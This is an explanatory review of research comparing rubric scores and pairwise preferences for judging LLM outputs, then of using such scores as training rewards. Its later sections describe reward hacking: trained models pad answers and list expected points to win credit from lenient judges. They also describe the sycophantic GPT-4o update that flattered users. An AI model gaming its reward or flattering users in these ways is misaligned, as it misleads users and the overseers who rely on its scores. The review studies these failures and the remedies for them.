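Separate scores are worth publishing only if they measure quality at least as well as a simpler judgement would. Researchers have tested this by judging the same kinds of output in different ways, but each method has its own definition of quality. The better of two briefs is the one with more points under a rubric, but the one more experts prefer under comparative judgement. When the two results disagree, neither proves the other wrong, so a fair test needs a standard independent of both methods.

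### Three outside standards

Yang and colleagues found three such standards in earlier work: agreement between raters, an external criterion, and outputs built to differ in quality.

Agreement between raters is a weak standard because the raters may share a bias. Experiments with LLM judges often use agreement between the model and people instead, but the result can then depend on what task the people did. If the standard is human preferences, a pairwise judge does the same task as the people, while a rubric judge has to predict the result of a different task.

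An external criterion avoids this problem where one exists. JudgeBench, for example, uses correctness as the criterion and pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. Legal briefs have no such criterion, because the outcome of a case is a poor guide to the quality of the writing.

In constructed-quality experiments, researchers produce outputs that should differ in quality and check whether each method ranks them in the intended order. These experiments only show how the methods handle the kind of difference the researchers built in.

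### JudgmentBench

*JudgmentBench*, which Yang and colleagues published in May 2026 and later extended, uses answers deliberately written at different levels of quality. They took 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief, from a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task. Claude Opus 4.6 then did every task at three levels. The prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance) and set them all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate".

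The researchers generated 50 documents for each task and level and deliberately kept the levels hard to tell apart. In a trial, GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent document to the good one in only 69 of 100 comparisons.

Fifty-one lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience took part. For each task, a lawyer saw one document from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task, so no lawyer used both on the same documents. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

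| Measure | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For rubrics, the second row compares the scores of two documents and counts a tie as half. The difference is 12.7 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6).

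The rank correlations are much further apart than the percentages because they pool many judgements. Yang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each task's preferences and averaged each task's rubric scores. Each of the 90 pairs of levels (three per task) has 17 preferences. If each preference is right 66.9% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority will be right about 64% of the time, so pooling widens the gap from 13 points to 29.

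The actual results were similar. Pooled preferences put 91% of the pairs in the intended order, compared with 57% for pooled rubric scores, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

The relevant figure depends on how an evaluator will use the method. A leaderboard with many votes per pair can expect roughly the larger advantage, but a law firm that asks one partner to choose between two drafts should expect the smaller one. Individual lawyers were unreliable. When two of them compared the same two levels on the same task, they favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, though they usually saw different documents.

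Pooling is also limited because it removes only random errors. Pooled preferences will approach the intended order as long as lawyers lean towards it on average. Collecting more rubric scores gives a more exact estimate of how the rubric ranks the levels, which may not be the intended order.

Eight LLM judges also recovered the order better by comparing documents than by applying the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher level in 89.0% of its comparisons, well above the lawyers' figure, but in only 46.5% when it used the rubrics.

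### How much of the result is length?

In 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, the higher-level document was also the longer one. Excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. A judge who always picked the longer document would have been right more often than either the lawyers or Claude.

To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent document in each pair stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the lower-level one, which had been shorter, to be longer than the excellent one by about the same amount. The excellent document won 43.7% of comparisons, down from 70.3%.

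The researchers then split the original advantage into a part due to length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q:

share before = 0.5 + Q + L

share after = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. This estimate is imprecise, and the share due to other factors could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

On this model, lawyers would prefer the excellent document 57.0% of the time if length favoured neither document. That is not much better than the 54.2% from the rubrics, although the figures are not strictly comparable. Most of the repeated pairs contained an excellent document and an intermediate one, which should be the easiest comparison. The lawyers also did not score the lengthened documents with the rubrics, so the experiment does not show how much length affected the rubric scores.

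Some of this 66% may reflect better content rather than bias, since Claude may have added useful material when it lengthened the weaker documents. How much the documents differed in length also mattered little in the original comparisons. Lawyers favoured the higher level 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences in length, and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest.

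Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. This raises a further doubt, because if comparisons draw on tacit expertise, as their supporters argue, the most experienced lawyers should benefit most. However, the senior group had only seven lawyers. They may have been less impressed by length, or their standards of quality may have differed from those reflected in the model-written documents.

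### Why the rubrics did so badly

In about three-quarters of the comparisons between levels on a single criterion, both documents received the same points. Excellent documents earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of these comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. A likely reason is that the same model wrote all three levels from the same source passages, so the documents may often have contained the same facts. Some rubrics also had few criteria, such as the one for a question about which form to file for a contested proxy statement, which had only two.

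Yang and colleagues checked 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities in Claude's prompt, mostly completeness. The rubrics may therefore have done little to measure nuance or judgement. Shen and colleagues' RRD would have split any criterion that most sample documents passed, but nobody had tested these rubrics on the three levels beforehand.

Penalties caused a separate problem for GPT-5.4. The table shows its average rubric scores.

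| | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Points deducted | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

GPT-5.4 gave the excellent documents the most points for content but the lowest total scores. It deducted points for every occurrence of a fault, such as irrelevant material, and a longer document can contain more faults.

Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's rubric scores put an average of 71% of the pairs in the intended order, up from 37%. Its pooled preferences also put 71% in order, so for this judge, preferences did better on that measure only because of the deductions. However, the researchers removed the deductions after seeing the results, and a client would want an invented citation to count against a brief. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores, raising the share of tasks on which excellent documents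 scored higher than intermediate ones from 57% to 63%.

Another limitation is that the prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real briefs are often strong in one respect and weak in another, and an overall preference hides the most in those cases. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs of documents with mixed qualities and found a similar gap: preferences matched the intended order in 58% of comparisons, and rubrics in 45%. This evidence is weak because no lawyers judged the documents and the only judge, GPT-5.4, has a known problem with penalties.

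In an October 2026 review of legal grading, Nagl criticises *JudgmentBench* on similar grounds. Nagl argues that nobody had validated its rubrics against graded answers, and that real answers differ in the legal issues they cover, a difference rubrics are good at detecting. Nagl adds that a grade based only on comparisons can change when the other students in the group are different.

Nagl contrasts the benchmark with a 2026 study by Kevin Cope and colleagues, in which GPT-5 graded 205 student scripts from four US law exams. With the professor's rubric, its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric. Comparing scripts in pairs with the rubric did no better than scoring them one at a time. But measuring agreement with the professor favours the rubric, because the professor wrote it. Nagl, who is developing rubric judges, acknowledges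 that this work may bias the review towards them.

### One overall score or several

*JudgmentBench* varied both the number of judgements and whether they were relative or absolute. Two other studies used only absolute judgements and varied only the number of scores the judge gave.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, May 2026) used school essays and responses to instructions. People had already given each text an overall score. They had also scored the essays on separate qualities, such as organisation, and given the responses a yes-or-no verdict on each part of the instruction.

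GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both now old, scored the same texts in both ways. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of texts that two raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. For the essays, each range spans the results for the different qualities.

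| Texts | Overall score | Separate scores, one call each | Separate scores, all in one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, task 1 | 0.437 | 0.362–0.497 | 0.388–0.464 |
| Essays, task 4 | 0.695 | 0.627–0.673 | 0.595–0.696 |
| Essays, task 6 | 0.629 | 0.524–0.610 | 0.510–0.652 |
| Responses to instructions | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.167 |

Splitting the judgement helped for four of the five qualities on the first essay task, but it did not reliably help on the other two tasks. Huynh and colleagues suggest this is because the judge had to weigh many things at once under the overall rubric for task 1, so splitting it made the work easier, while the overall rubrics for the other tasks were simpler.

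Most of the drop for instructions came from asking for all the verdicts in one call, where the judge was strongly biased towards "yes". This problem may be smaller now, since in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments with newer models, marking the whole rubric at once usually made little difference to accuracy.

The rest of the drop may come from how tau handles ties. The judge's scores were averages weighted by the probability of each possible answer, so they would rarely tie, but people's yes-or-no verdicts often do. If people said "yes" to half the criteria, a judge that scored every "yes" above every "no" would reach a tau of only 0.71. If they said "yes" to 80%, the maximum would be 0.57. For overall scores spread evenly over five points, it would be 0.89. If the paper's figure for instructions compares individual verdicts, as its description of the method suggests, 0.464 could be as good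 a result as 0.536.

People's overall scores did not fully agree with their separate scores, so no judge could fully match both. On the essays, where different people gave each kind, tau between the two kinds of score was 0.59 to 0.68. On the instructions, the same three experts gave both, and tau was still only about 0.54.

Editing the rubrics had a more consistent effect than splitting them. When the researchers added three example essays and some context to the separate criteria, and used a separate model call for each, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose for every quality on every essay task. On task 1, agreement was then higher for all five qualities than for the overall score.

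*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, April 2026) reported a larger gap in favour of overall scores. Llama 3.1 70B did best of the five open-weight models tested. Its highest weighted kappa with human scores was 0.601 for one overall score, 0.414 averaged over three qualities and 0.321 averaged over six.

However, each figure comes from a different collection of essays, with different writers, raters and scales, so the number of scores may not explain the difference. Agreement also varied widely among the scores being averaged. In the collection with six scores, kappa was 0.566 for cohesion, nearly as high as for the overall score, but only 0.203 for grammar. Llama's grammar scores were about a point too low on a five-point scale, which lowers weighted kappa even when the essays are ranked correctly. Correcting for this strictness would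 remove part of the disagreement.

When Llama was given the full text of the rubric instead of a prompt that only named the qualities, its kappa rose from 0.533 to 0.601 for overall scores but fell from 0.321 to 0.235 for the six separate scores. Kucia and colleagues suggest that a long rubric for several qualities gives the judge too many constraints to apply at once.

Length is also a problem for the human scores used as the standard here. In the collection with overall scores, essay length correlated at 0.71 with the human scores and at 0.47 with Llama's. A judge that ignored length would agree less with these raters, even if its assessments of the writing were better.

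### Evidence that favours rubrics

Scoring with a rubric can also match human preferences better than direct comparison does. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (July 2026), experts compared pairs of feedback on students' essays and chose one from each. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 125 of 136 pairs (91.9%) when it scored the feedback with detailed criteria, and on 107 (78.7%) when it compared the two pieces directly. The essays were new, but the researchers had developed the rubric for this kind of feedback, so a ready-made rubric might do less well.

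The two methods can also work together. *ResearchQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions from 75 academic fields, reports that pairwise judges disagreed with experts less often when given a rubric for the question. The *JudgmentBench* lawyers made their comparisons without a rubric, so their results don't show whether one would have helped.

### Confident wording and near-equal answers

Irrelevant features may also sway absolute scores less than preferences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, April 2025) tested whether such features change a judge's verdict. Its absolute method was a single score from 1 to 7, so it did not test rubrics with several criteria. The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all now old.

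The researchers had each judge choose between pairs of responses. They then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more learned and wordy, or more flattering, while leaving the facts and any mistakes unchanged. When the judge saw the pair again, its preference flipped in about 35% of cases. When the response with the higher absolute score was counted as the winner instead, the winner changed in about 9% of cases. The rates were nearly the same for all three kinds of rewriting.

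Some of those flips could be reasonable, since a rewritten response may be clearer as well as more confident. The experiment didn't include a neutral rewrite for comparison, so it can't show how many verdicts would have flipped after any change of wording. Absolute scores could also flip less often simply because they are less sensitive to differences of any kind.

A second test addresses part of this objection. Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as including certain keywords, and told the judges to consider only those rules. They then made the rule-breaking responses more assertive. The judges' pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when a response broke only one or two rules, but they still identified the response that followed all three when they gave absolute scores.

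The judges also rarely declared a tie in pairwise comparisons, although they were allowed to. When both responses followed every rule, 2% to 7% of the pairwise verdicts were ties, depending on the judge, while 85% to 93% of the absolute scores were equal. A judge that avoids ties has to pick a winner even when both responses follow every rule, and tone may then be the only difference left between them.

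Comparisons are less vulnerable than absolute scoring to at least one kind of manipulation. Nagl cites a 2024 study in which they better resisted adversarial phrases written to raise any response's score.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested how consistently language models judge two nearly equal answers. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared two good answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, in random order, and also scored each answer separately 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the comparisons went against the judge's own most common verdict. On one question 56% did, which was possible only because the judges could also declare a tie. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a scale from 1 to 10.

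Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can make a negligible difference look like a clear win. The high scores may also partly explain the result, because both answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which leaves little room to show that one is better.

Single scores were also unstable, with a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. If an evaluator scored each answer once and the true gap was 0.19 to 0.36 points, the worse answer would score higher 34% to 41% of the time, ignoring ties. Individual comparisons went against their majority much less often. The majority verdict from 11 comparisons matched the verdict from 50 comparisons 95% of the time, although the closest questions needed more than 50. The study therefore supports repeating judgements of either kind, but it doesn't show that scores are more reliable than preferences.

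### Why the results conflict

| Study | What it compared | Standard | Better result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Rubrics and preferences for legal documents | Three constructed levels | Preferences | The higher level was nearly always longer |
| Huynh and colleagues | One overall score and separate scores | Human scores of the same kind | Mixed | Each method had its own human standard |
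| Kucia and colleagues | One overall score and separate scores for essays | Human scores | Overall scores | Different essays for each method |
| *Beyond Score Prediction* | A rubric and direct comparison for feedback on essays | Experts' preferences | Rubric | One kind of text and 136 pairs |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Preferences and a single score from 1 to 7 | Checkable rules, and the judge's own earlier verdict | Single scores | No rubric with several criteria |
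| Yagubyan | Repeated preferences and repeated scores | Stability | Neither | 29 questions, and no measure of correctness |

The results of Yang and colleagues conflict most sharply with those of Tripathi and colleagues, but both are consistent with comparisons being sensitive to how a response looks and sounds. In *JudgmentBench*, the most visible feature was length, and the document that was supposed to win was nearly always longer. Tripathi and colleagues added assertive wording to the response that was supposed to lose. When Yang and colleagues made the weaker documents longer, their lawyers also began to choose the wrong one more often than not. Whether comparisons beat absolute scores may therefore depend largely on whether the best responses also look and sound best.

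The rubrics also differed. *Beyond Score Prediction* developed criteria for the kind of text it judged, while the *JudgmentBench* rubrics were written for another purpose and gave both documents in most pairs the same points on most criteria. Tripathi and colleagues used no list of criteria, so their result supports absolute scoring but not rubrics in particular.

Third, the researchers combined different numbers of judgements. *JudgmentBench* pooled about 17 preferences per pair to calculate its rank correlation of 0.908, whereas Tripathi and colleagues examined individual verdicts. Pooling would correct much of the random instability that Yagubyan measured, but not a preference for long or confident answers that most judges share.

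None of these studies tested all four combinations of absolute or relative judgement with one or several verdicts. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by testing all four with the same judges and outputs, using a rubric already tested on similar outputs and better answers that were no longer than the worse ones.

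## What happens when the scores are used to train models

Most of the experiments so far used scores to judge finished outputs. Developers also use scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many responses and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is a harder test of the scores, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the response.

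### Why small errors grow

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Scoring errors can be random (noise) or systematic (bias), such as extra credit for something like length or flattery. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that mistakes in applying a rubric only make an evaluation less exact, but a systematic mistake during training gives the model an incentive to exploit it.

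Nearly all the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and each response gets

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the score of any long response. A short response with a true quality of 0.6 scores 0.6, and a long one with a true quality of 0.5 scores 0.7. In a group of two, their advantages are −1 and +1, so the model learns to write more responses like the worse one. Over thousands of questions, this can raise the score while quality falls, which researchers call reward hacking. A judge that added 0.2 to every response would do no harm, because the group's average would rise by the same amount.

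The reward can come from preferences or from a rubric. With preferences, developers collect many comparisons and fit a reward model to them, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model gives each response a single number. With a rubric, an LLM judge marks each new response.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 scientific ones. Language models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. One version of the reward was

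reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the key, the reward is simply 1 or 0, so final-answer scoring is a special case of this formula.

Scoring on more criteria helps models learn from hard questions. If a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly, all eight responses in a group will be wrong 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A yes-or-no reward then gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing from that question. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward when training a model to rewrite search queries. Rewards differed within 44% of groups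 with a graded reward, compared with 6.5% with a yes-or-no one.

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a judge that gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10. Their best rubric method beat this approach by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, both in relative terms. In that method, the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall score, instead of separate scores being added up.

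In a further experiment, they trained models on some HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. The table shows the test scores.

| Reward during training | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Overall score guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12.

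GPT-4o mini both provided the rewards and scored the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain on HealthBench may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA Diamond is more reliable because that test has an answer key. None of the baselines used a reward model fitted to preferences, so the study does not show that rubrics are a better reward than preferences.

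### Research plans judged by experts

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had experts judge the result of rubric training. Language models extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers. The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B to write a plan for each goal, and an unchanged copy of the model graded the plans. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and cost-efficient. Because longer plans tend to meet more criteria, the researchers limited plans to 750 words and deducted one point, the most a plan could earn, from any that ran longer.

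For each of 100 goals, three experts from a group of 25 compared the model's plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons. They also preferred it for meeting the requirements (77.1%) and for soundness (72.5%), but less often for clarity (43.7%) and feasibility (36.4%). This is good evidence that rubric training can improve quality as experts judge it, while making plans somewhat less simple.

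Training for longer would probably have made the plans worse. The grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, so the researchers used the model from step 100. The grader's scores for cost-efficiency also rose while Claude's fell. The experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that Claude's cost-efficiency scores were right.

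Even the stronger judges were only moderately reliable. GPT-5, the best of the three judges, agreed with the majority of experts on which plan was better overall in 75.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.44. But a judge that always chose the trained model's plan might have agreed about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts in only 50.0% of cases. This casts some doubt on its use for deciding when to stop training, although for that it graded plans against rubrics instead of choosing the better plan overall.

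The judges were also much stricter than the experts on individual criteria. They agreed 89% to 98% of the time when most experts said that a plan failed a criterion, but only 22% to 49% of the time when most experts said that it passed. The experts tended to give credit if a plan addressed the criterion even imperfectly. Strictness that lowers every plan's score equally does not affect GRPO, but a judge that fails almost everything leaves few differences between scores for the model to learn from.

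### Length, flattery and confidence

Training on preferences reinforces whatever sways the people or models that make the comparisons. Arena's voters favour longer responses, and LLM judges often change their preference when a losing response is made more assertive or flattering. A model can learn to write longer, more assertive or more flattering responses more easily than it can learn to be right more often. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models tend to learn from length, formatting and the biases of the people who made the comparisons. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues in which training a model to score well on one reward model eventually lowered its score on a second, which served as the standard for quality.

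The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

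Users' preferences also failed to expose the problem before the release. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's automatic tests generally gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. It had no specific test for flattery, but said afterwards that it would add one. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy a flattering reply at first and only later discover that the advice was bad.

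The case does not isolate the effect of preferences. A thumbs-up rates one response without comparing it to another, and OpenAI changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

### Rubric scores that rise while quality falls

A model trained on rubric scores can exploit mistakes by the judge or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the same responses with the same rubrics.

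Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the new credit was false by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

The mistakes were of three kinds. In the hospital example, one criterion required a response to explain that the hospital admits sicker patients, who would die more often even with equally good care. A judge might wrongly pass a response that

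- states only half of this (36.0% of the mistakes were of this kind),
- implies it without saying it (34.6%), or
- makes a related but less precise point about the patients' health (29.4%).

*MetaRubric* (2026) found that judges gave credit for content that was missing altogether. In its experiments, training Qwen3-8B on HealthBench raised the training reward but lowered the scores from three stronger judges.

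A better judge can't fix a gap in the rubric. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge during training, the panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of medical prompts if it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% if it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall score fell by 1.02 points.

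Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. A rubric's writer can list the facts a response should contain, but not every way it could be false, padded or irrelevant. Gunjal and colleagues had a similar difficulty with criteria for common pitfalls. Removing them left the trained model's score unchanged at 37.2%, perhaps because a language model had not predicted the right pitfalls.

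The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and no people compared the two models' responses. But LLM judges usually favour long responses, and here they preferred the original model even though the trained model's responses were much longer, so their preference is less likely to be just a bias.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how a model can raise its reward by listing expected points. Before training, the researchers edited a model's responses to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless test did not lower the reward, because no criterion penalized it.

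They then trained Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum of the criteria. Its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which they call coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is scored on separate criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, that check whether a response makes the right decision for the user and states it clearly. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

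The damage depended on the type of task. Two LLM judges that saw no rubric mostly preferred the original model's medical responses but almost always preferred the trained model's creative and practical writing. The researchers do not know why writing improved. The models trained in these experiments were all small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest models is uncertain.

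### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest remedy is to stop training before reward hacking sets in, but the training score doesn't show when that is. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends also tracking the scores of a second, stronger judge from a different model family. A consistent difference in leniency would keep the gap between the two judges' scores constant, so a widening gap is a sign of reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and a program calculates how much less probable those responses would be without it. This difference shrinks while the model is learning to follow the rubric without seeing it. In each of four training runs, the measure correlated at 0.91 or higher with the panel's scores.

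Another remedy is to change how the scores are combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of them. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. A response then can't make up for a missed decision by meeting easy criteria in the same group.

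| Reward used to train Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be met in full | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score after reading the same criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter responses barely helped, so length was not the main cause. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, and one overall score guided by the rubric did as well as ProRubric. Every trained version still scored far below the original model on appropriateness, although the original's cautious responses met fewer of the coverage criteria.

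Yu and colleagues use a stricter rule for questions about images. A response gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. They also try to prevent judging mistakes. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time, a language model that hasn't seen the correct value, and so can't copy it, extracts the value from the response and a program checks it. For other criteria, the judge does not see the image, so it cannot fill in what the response left out.

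Compared with rewarding the final answer alone, this method modestly raised Qwen3-VL-30B's average on 15 benchmarks, from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2 with three different training sets. For both methods, the researchers reported the saved version of the model that scored best on those same benchmarks, which probably makes all the averages slightly too high.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) creates new criteria during training by comparing responses. A judge model writes weighted criteria based on how two responses differ, then gives a score from −2 to 2 on each. The reward is the weighted average of these scores. To save time, the system compares each response in a group with one randomly chosen member, which takes seven comparisons for eight responses instead of 28. If one response to the hospital question recommends closing the hospital and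 the other doesn't, the judge can add a criterion for unsupported advice, which no fixed rubric contained. Jia and colleagues report consistent gains over a conventional reward model. But the judge still has to recognise which difference matters, and a persuasive mistake could mislead it.

The choice of judge also affects how much a model improves. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B with the same rubrics but five different judges. Training raised its HealthBench score from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Averaging two judges' scores gave 0.307, which was worse than using the better of the two alone.

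They did better by taking the judges' uncertainty into account. Each judge gives a probability to every rating from 1 to 5, and its weight is

weight = 1 / (1 + variance of its rating)

A judge that is certain of a 4 has a weight of 1. A judge split evenly between 2 and 4 has an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. Their combined rating is therefore (4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5, or about 3.7, instead of the unweighted average of 3.5. If the judges' ratings are too far apart, the method gives the response the average reward of its group, so the response has no effect on training.

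The full method scored 0.364 on HealthBench, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. But GPT-4o mini graded the HealthBench answers and was also one of the two training judges. On half of GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, the full method's accuracy was 0.412 and the best single judge's was 0.406, a difference of less than one question.

*STAR-GRPO* (2026) also reduces the influence of rewards that seem unreliable. Its model scored higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO under an independent judge (0.317 versus 0.271), but lower under the judge used in training (0.549 versus 0.564). A developer who looked only at the training score would have chosen the model that did worse under the independent judge.
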